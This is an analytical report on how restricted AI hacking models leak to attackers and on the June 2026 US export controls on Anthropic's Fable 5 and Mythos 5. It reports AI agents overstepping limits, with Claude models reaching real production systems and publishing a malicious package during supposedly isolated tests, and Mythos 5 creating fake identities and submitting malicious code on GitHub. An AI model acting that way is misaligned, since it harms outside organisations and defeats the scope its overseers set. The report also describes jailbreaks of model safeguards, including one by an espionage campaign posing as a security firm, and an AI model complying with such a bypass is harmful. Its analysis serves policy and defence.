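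SiliconANGLE and Fortune (2026) both took the story from Bloomberg, whose account relies on one unnamed person, backed by documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and saw no sign of activity beyond the vendor. Anthropic's statement makes the story more credible but doesn't confirm it. The claim that the group didn't use Mythos for hacking comes only from the unnamed person.

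If the story is right, the weak point was a supplier, and checking every defender in Project Glasswing would not have let Anthropic prevent the breach. The login rules that Anthropic and OpenAI now set for members would help against stolen passwords, but only if contractors have to follow them too. The rules help less when an employee lends out a login on purpose, because the provider then has to notice unusual activity on the account.

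A dishonest penetration tester at an approved firm would be harder still to catch, because she has a real login and a good reason to ask for exploits. Background checks and limits on the number of users make it less likely that such a person has access, and records of her requests would help investigators afterwards.

An approved user can also do harm unintentionally, because an AI agent may attack systems outside the scope its user set. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had accessed the real systems of three organizations during security tests that were supposed to be isolated (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). One model reached a production database, and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. Anthropic had found a fourth case by September, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another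 Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 also went too far in a July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). None of these incidents gave an attacker access to a model. But they suggest that a penetration-testing firm should not only tell an agent which systems it may touch but also block its network access to all others.

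### Getting past the safeguards

Someone who gets past the safeguards on a public model can use its restricted capabilities without an approved account. This matters more now that developers offer their most capable models to the public with safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke in on every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Anyone can use Astra, so only the safeguards keep that ability from an anonymous user.

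Attackers have got past safeguards before. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in the fall of 2025, the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. The operators, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used Claude while posing as employees of a security company doing defensive work. Claude's safeguards failed, but Anthropic eventually detected the campaign through its monitoring and banned the accounts.

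Safeguards on hosted models have probably improved since then. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested simple techniques for bypassing the safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The techniques worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time on GLM-5.3 but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. A patient attacker would also try more than simple techniques, so the result is better evidence that GLM-5.3 is easy to misuse than that Claude is hard to misuse.

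A provider that learns of a weakness in its hosted safeguards can fix it for every user at once. It can also find and close accounts that keep probing the safeguards.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs only enough access to collect good examples, not the stronger model's parameters.

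On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do distill models, and the practice is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing ones.

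It is less clear how much distillation has helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the answer, and neither gave figures that would settle the question.

Hacking skill may also be harder to copy by distillation than other skills, because a public model refuses most requests for exploits and a distiller would collect few examples of them. A White House memorandum of April 23 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on some tests. After the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, The Decoder suggested that this shortfall could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was poor at writing exploits.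 But Kimi K3 might have done badly for other reasons, such as too little training on security work.

Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) disputes the memorandum's general claim, citing the cyber abilities of GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. The training of its successor, GLM-5.3, partly supports him. Z.ai had that model practice cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A model that learns by trying attacks and seeing which ones work can improve beyond the examples it started from.

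Developers can slow distillation by looking for groups of accounts that send similar requests in bulk. This should be easier for a restricted model, which has relatively few users, all of them identified. However, even blocking distillation completely would not stop a competitor that can build its own practice environments.

### Open-weight models

Independent progress is the route with the most evidence, because anyone can test a published model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed models. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out how a program works, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, which puts it four months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind.

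AISI then tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from the previous November, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even then. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

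Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. AISI tested it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It was much further behind at exploiting flaws. On 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the best models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

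But Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did complete the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so by that measure Kimi K3 was only three months behind. The two best closed models, however, completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 did well on bounded technical tasks and was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen succeed at a multi-stage attack scenario. In open-ended searches for flaws in real products, it made progress but had no confirmed success. Irregular attributes the remaining gap mainly to poor reliability over long operations, and less to a lack of basic security knowledge.

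Long tasks widen the gap because each step is another chance to fail. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't retry completes 32 steps in a row about 72 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that falls to about 19 percent. Real models can retry, but a slightly less reliable model still finishes far fewer attacks.

### How long the lead lasts

GLM-5.3 reduced the lead further in August. Axios reported that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. Fasano and colleagues concluded in September that attackers now had access to models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic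 had announced five months earlier.

GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, non-identical test. NIST estimated GLM-5.3's overall lag at around four months, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated six to seven using an index from the research organization Epoch AI. For comparison, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in general capabilities, three months more than AISI found on short cyber tasks.

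| Open-weight model | What the evaluator measured | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | About 4 | AsiaOne, citing NIST |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 | Barry |

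A reasonable estimate of the head start in late 2026 is four to seven months. It is nearer four for bounded work, such as building an exploit for a known flaw, and seven or more for attacking a whole network without human help. Ee and Kraprayoon estimated eight months, which is above both figures. In the earlier illustration, with a median repair time of 90 days, an eight-month head start left 31 usable flaws. Seven months would leave about 40, and four months about 80.

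The estimate has two weaknesses. First, AISI's June comparisons used closed models that the public could already buy, and AISI warned that they didn't predict how quickly open-weight models would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 has since come close on writing exploits, but nobody yet knows how long an open-weight model will take to match Astra on Zero Energy. Second, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

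Restricted access gives defenders little protection between a patch's publication and its installation. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on six recent Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Just loading a web page could have exposed a user's files and saved passwords, and the computing cost about $1,000. An attacker could have done the same right away, without access to Mythos.

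Z.ai tried a small version of trusted access when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks for further safety work and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. At the pace in the earlier illustration, defenders would remove about a tenth of their flaws in two weeks. Publication can't be reversed, so a longer delay would be one of the few ways to limit how much capability reaches attackers this way. Z.ai had added filters and trained the model to refuse malicious requests, but GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks.

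Z.ai also had a serious argument for publishing. According to Baptista and Chen, it wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools that a few closed-model companies would otherwise control. A freelance bug hunter who can't get help with an exploit from OpenAI or Anthropic can get it from GLM-5.3, but so can a criminal.

A shortage of chips may well lengthen Chinese developers' lag, but GLM-5.3 arrived two months after some observers doubted they could keep up. In June, Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios for *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model.

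### Stolen weights

A thief who copied a restricted model's weights (its parameters) would have everything an open-weight model offers, without waiting for a comparable one to be released. There is much less evidence for this route than for the others. The people who reportedly gained access to Mythos did so through a vendor's account, and Anthropic saw no sign that they had reached its own systems.

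The size of the models gives developers some protection against theft. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular, which is 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A closed model of similar size would take a long time to copy over a connection that the developer deliberately keeps slow. Developers can also keep the weights on only a few machines and require two employees to approve any transfer. A thief would also need a server full of expensive chips to run the model. A state or a rich criminal gang could afford that, but a state is more likely to have someone inside the company.

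### Criminals and states

Supporters of restricting a model usually argue that, even if attackers can get a comparable one within months, the restriction still delays them, raises their costs and makes them easier to trace.

Restricting access does delay most criminals. A gang that extorts hospitals can't train a frontier model and probably can't distill one either, so it has to wait for someone else to publish one. Until then, it has to use a hosted model, and the provider may notice the gang and close its account.

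The arguments from cost and traceability hold only until a comparable open-weight model appears. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware leaves no record with a provider. Cheap hosted models are also improving, which worries the researchers in Johnson's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026).

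Criminals may be slow to use AI's new hacking abilities. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers still do well from flaws that are years old, and in September he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. He expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack. If he is right, developers should worry more about giving criminals an agent that can attack a network by itself than one that finds new flaws. Closed models also have their longest lead in autonomous attacks, so restricting access does the most good there.

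In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes the wave of serious flaws disclosed in October 2026 as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialize. But the PHP flaws in that wave don't show that open-weight models enabled the attackers, because details of those flaws had leaked.

The argument that restriction is pointless is much stronger for well-funded states. They employ their own experts and can pay for training or spend years placing an agent inside a company. Booz Allen reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous attack tools against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. The firm doesn't identify the model, and it is a consultancy that calls for faster spending on offense and defense. Still, the report is plausible given what published models can do.

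Even so, the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign chose a hosted American model, and Anthropic caught them. Traceability helped against a state when the best model for the job was hosted. A state that can run GLM-5.3 on its own machines has less reason to risk being caught this way, except for tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

Many governments bought spyware from Hacking Team because they couldn't build it. Without an AI industry, such governments would have to wait for an open-weight model or find a company willing to sell them an attack tool built on one. Restricting a model delays them by some months, as it does criminals.

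## What happened when the US put export controls on two AI models?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to keep two Anthropic AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from foreign attackers. For two weeks no customer anywhere, including American defenders, could use them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls on June 12 and withdrew them on June 30, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Nobody has published measurements of how this affected defenders or attackers.

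### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and some Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

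Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got past some of the safeguards, and Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. People familiar with Amazon say that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

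Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two different accounts of the next day. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. Both accounts could be true if the early conversations were vague.

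Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg. Export law counts anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident as foreign, so the order also covered many Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had turned both models off for everyone.

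### How the controls ended

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under export controls. The list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

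The version with fewer safeguards became available again first because the government could name the people who would use it. The June 26 letter was in effect a trusted-access program whose members the government chose.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In the letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He presented these as promises rather than license terms, since the company no longer needed a license.

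Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's side of the settlement. Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised computing power for government research and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for the rest of Project Glasswing, including the partners abroad, even though the legal requirement no longer applied.

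### An "is informed" letter

New export controls usually apply to everyone and appear in public rules. BIS can act faster by sending one company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, saying that it needs a license for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never used one to cut off every foreign national from a product.

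The law firm Mayer Brown analyzed the order in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and identified two legal grounds:

- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b)** of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

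Lutnick named that risk in his letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He didn't say who might divert the models or how, which is probably why Anthropic complained that the letter didn't explain the government's concern.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the risk a factual basis. It objects that the order covered foreigners from every country, while the second provision concerns a short list of countries. A broader rule makes some sense, because a Russian agency could buy access through a front company in Germany. But that doesn't explain why a Canadian engineer at Anthropic should need a license to work on the model.

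Four members of Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter, they asked Lutnick whether he had followed the public notice and interagency process that the 2018 law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and that "is informed" letters don't need the review that license applications get (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony doesn't settle whether the 2018 law, which Lutnick had also cited, required a review.

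### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic's customers never receive a copy of the model, so the order had to treat some part of their use as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things the government might have meant to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Showing them to a foreign employee in the United States would probably be a deemed export. But a control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never see them. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could deny access to some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

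The government could plausibly claim that export law covers some of the models' answers. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. As the rules on intrusion software show, an unpublished explanation of how to build an exploit can meet that definition. However, Lutnick's order applied to the models as a whole, and he didn't identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone make. A control on answers would also have left most of the models' uses alone, because help with tasks like spreadsheets doesn't require an export license.

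The remaining theory, that giving someone access to the model is an export, was the only one broad enough to justify the whole order. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer's prompt and the model's reply don't amount to one. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. Fable users don't see the model's weights or source code.

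The same essay sets out the best counterargument, which is distillation. If a foreign company can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, access gradually gives away part of the technology. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers do this. The essay responds by comparing the model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Skilled people can sometimes work back from object code to something like the source code, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

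The comparison is useful, but it covers only foreigners inside the country, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. Distillation is also a more practical threat than the comparison suggests, if the US agencies are right that Chinese companies do it on an industrial scale. Even so, distillation would justify watching for bulk requests or limiting them, but it is a weak reason to treat one question from one foreign customer as an export of the model.

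BIS's record also counts against the order. Mayer Brown cites the 2014 advisory opinion on cloud software and two earlier ones, from 2009 and 2011. Companies have relied on all three. In January, the House voted for a bill on remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked authority over it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the underlying problem as the export of "access to capability rather than possession of technology."

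Legal opinion was divided at first. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The order looks legally defensible as applied to foreign staff who handle the weights, but weak as applied to customers, who were nearly everyone it affected.

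One customer, Legion LegalTech, is an American company with employees in Canada. It sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted without a court decision on whether access to the models counts as an export.

### The government's account

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI and now a presidential adviser, gave the fullest public defense of the order in a post summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to get past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's full hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw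 the model, and acted "reluctantly" only after Amodei refused. Sacks found the refusal odd from a company that presents itself as putting safety first and had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon.

Officials had also worried about Mythos before the Amazon report. Herrera and Nolan cite The Washington Post's account of a dispute over Project Glasswing. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

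These worries help explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable. The jailbreak of Fable wasn't an obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who already had Anthropic's consent to use its hacking abilities. But if officials no longer trusted Anthropic's choice of partners, it made sense for them to stop access to Mythos too and restore it for partners on a list they controlled. This is consistent with Kessler's testimony to the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an assessment of the risks of spreading the model.

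The news outlet Semafor reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The government has not published its evidence on this point or its assessment of the Amazon finding.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic agreed that the researchers had got past a safeguard but said the results were minor. When it ran the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic considers a jailbreak serious only if it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

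Anthropic also explained that its safeguards had blocked such commonplace work because it sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only gets into the margin lets the user do something that Anthropic had blocked out of caution.

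This argument is good but doesn't fully fit the facts. In its own explanation, Anthropic counts finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests, which lie outside the margin and are supposed to be stopped by the classifiers. The safeguards therefore partly failed, even if the result was harmless. Officials could reasonably wonder what else might get through, and testing what weaker models can do doesn't settle that question.

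More broadly, Anthropic objected to the standard, saying that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks and that recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter arrived.

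The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how dangerous the finding was. Its retests are specific enough for others to repeat. Anthropic also says that testers from CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If CAISI put it that way, the department's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, which had prompted the order. The government may have had classified evidence to the contrary, but Sacks's public argument depends on the jailbreak being serious, and he didn't show that it unlocked anything specific to Mythos.

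The evidence about how Anthropic behaved is much less clear. An unnamed source told Axios that a "lack of seriousness" had led to the order, and that a quick fix or a pause would have prevented it. Anthropic did develop a fix within the next two weeks, so it could perhaps have offered to start on one that Friday. But if the company's account is right, it had a 90-minute deadline, which left little time to make any offer.

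Many people suspected the order was revenge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Sacks said the two disputes were unrelated. Officials told Axios that they singled out Anthropic because no other developer's model had reached the level of Mythos. That is a coherent reason to treat the company differently, but it doesn't fit well with an order triggered by results that Haiku could match.

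### The open letter

In a letter on June 14, security specialists asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized the letter. More than 80 people signed it that day, and it soon had 126 signers, including at least 26 current or former heads of security, according to SC Media.

The signers made two main arguments. They said that the jailbreak only let the model review code for flaws, which programmers need to do to repair new software and decades of old code. They also said that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so American defenders would lose a tool while their adversaries kept theirs.

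Zack Korman, who co-founded a security startup, objected that the letter contradicted itself. He had a point. Defenders can switch to other models and lose little if those models are about as good. A strong need for Fable and Mythos would mean that they offer something the others don't, which attackers would want too. The signers could have avoided the problem by distinguishing the Amazon test results, which many models could produce, from long, complex jobs, at which Mythos is better. Korman also noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

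The government's case has the opposite weakness, because the more unusual the models' abilities are, the more harm it does to take them away from the organizations that were using them to repair important software.

### Moussouris's argument

Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text, knew more about the Amazon finding than the other outside critics because Anthropic had privately sent her the researchers' report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted themselves. By contrast, according to Mayer Brown, press reports had described the concern as access to abilities such as finding zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws.

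Moussouris argued that the model had done ordinary defensive work. Defenders need a model to repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write a test that confirms the patch works. In her view, this is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for security and "is not a guardrail bypass". She predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully remove the ability, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders.

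She compared the order to the 2013 controls on intrusion software, which had accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both times the government tried to stop attackers by restricting work that defenders also do. But the 2013 text described a kind of tool, while Lutnick's order covered everything the two models could do, including tasks unrelated to security. The order also had no exemption for defenders, and the Wassenaar negotiators had taken four years to write one for the 2013 controls.

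The main objection to Moussouris's view, raised by Kahn (2026) in *‘Fix this code’*, is that an attacker could use the same process to learn where a program is weak. Moussouris answers that defenders benefit more. That is plausible for people working on their own code, because they can install the repair while an attacker gets only a clue. It is less convincing for open-source code, because attackers can read it too and users may take months to install a patch.

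Her prediction about the fix was half right. Anthropic was able to stop the behavior by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. But the company admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, the kind of damage she had warned about.

Hiring Moussouris may have hurt Anthropic politically. Kahn cites an unnamed official who told Axios that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat", and who suggested that her role had made the dispute worse. She sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees.

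### What defenders lost

Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks and to Fable 5 for nearly three. Axios wrote that the loss "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies, but neither Axios nor the open letter gave figures. No organization has published a count of the flaws it would have found or fixed in that time.

The direct loss to defenders was probably small. They had used the new models for only three days, so few could have built them into their work. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. The earlier illustration of a 180-day head start gives a rough sense of scale. If defenders lost 14 of those days and did nothing in the meantime, attackers would end up with about 56 usable flaws instead of 50. The actual loss would have been smaller because defenders still had other models.

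Some of the harms lasted longer. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained that it restricted coding tasks more than before. A programmer who gets a weaker answer while debugging may miss a flaw, and nobody will record the miss. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier.

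The order also created work for customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that might send requests to the two models and check whether foreign staff used it. A company could break the rule without any employee logging in to Claude, for instance if its code-management system automatically sent a foreign colleague's work to Fable. A security team with members in several countries would have the same difficulty that companies described to BIS in 2015.

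The biggest harm may be uncertainty. A hospital or software maker that builds its repair process around one model now knows that the government can remove that model in an afternoon. On the same day as the partial release of Mythos, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

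An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process in which developers could share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. With that threat behind it, the process may give the government earlier warning of dangerous models. But defenders will wait longer for the same models, unless they are among the partners chosen for early access.

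### What attackers lost

The controls could have hindered attackers in two ways. For 19 days, they stopped anyone from using the Amazon technique on Fable 5, and they stopped foreign companies from collecting the model's answers for distillation. When the model came back, the new classifier blocked the Amazon technique almost completely, but Anthropic could have trained the classifier without a worldwide shutdown.

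Whether the shutdown protected anyone depends on what the jailbreak offered. If it gave access to Mythos's full abilities, as Sacks believed, the shutdown may have prevented serious attacks. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost Fable could get the same help elsewhere within minutes. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration that same week, he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware.

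Neither side has described an attack that used Fable 5. Anthropic said on June 12 that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion but did not claim that anyone had diverted the models. The state agencies he was worried about also had the least need of them. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable's results in Anthropic's tests, was Chinese and open-weight, so US export controls could not cut off their access to it.

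## Who counts as a defender, and who is left out?

In April 2026, about 50 organizations became the first defenders to get Anthropic's Mythos model. Most were large American companies whose software is widely used. Some Japanese banks got it in June, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency got it in September. Independent researchers could apply from October. By August, attackers could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the original Mythos at writing exploits, so the defenders who got Mythos later had little or no head start.

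### A short list or wide access

The main argument for a short list is that a few organizations can protect almost everyone. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix also protects hospitals without access to Mythos. Anthropic looked for partners whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By October, Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That is a lot for so few participants, but the count doesn't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

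A short list is also easier to guard. If each member independently has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker use its access over six months, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with 50 members, 18 percent with 200, and 86 percent with 2,000. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a large program can't rely on preventing every leak. Its operators also have to detect misuse quickly and close the account, though the attacker may have saved some exploits by then.

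OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) argues for wide access to AI that can hack. It says that limiting access to a very small group "misses the central challenge", because criminals already get useful help from existing models and better ones will spread. OpenAI wanted its access tiers to serve everyone from people securing their own code to organizations that protect others at scale.

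Wide access also helps find flaws that a short list of defenders would miss. Microsoft can fix Windows, but someone has to examine a hospital's own network to find a forgotten server or the script that a former employee wrote for its billing system.

R Street, an American think tank that favors free markets, wants the market to decide who gets the models, without tiers. It argues that if a bank and an attacker have the same AI system, the bank has the advantage because it can scan its private source code and fix the flaws it finds. This is a good argument for giving banks access, but it assumes that the bank has people who can act on the results. R Street also points out that cheap open-weight models can find some of the same flaws as Mythos. If those models are good enough, the defenders left out of Glasswing lost little. But in a market without checks, ransomware gangs could buy access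 as easily as banks.

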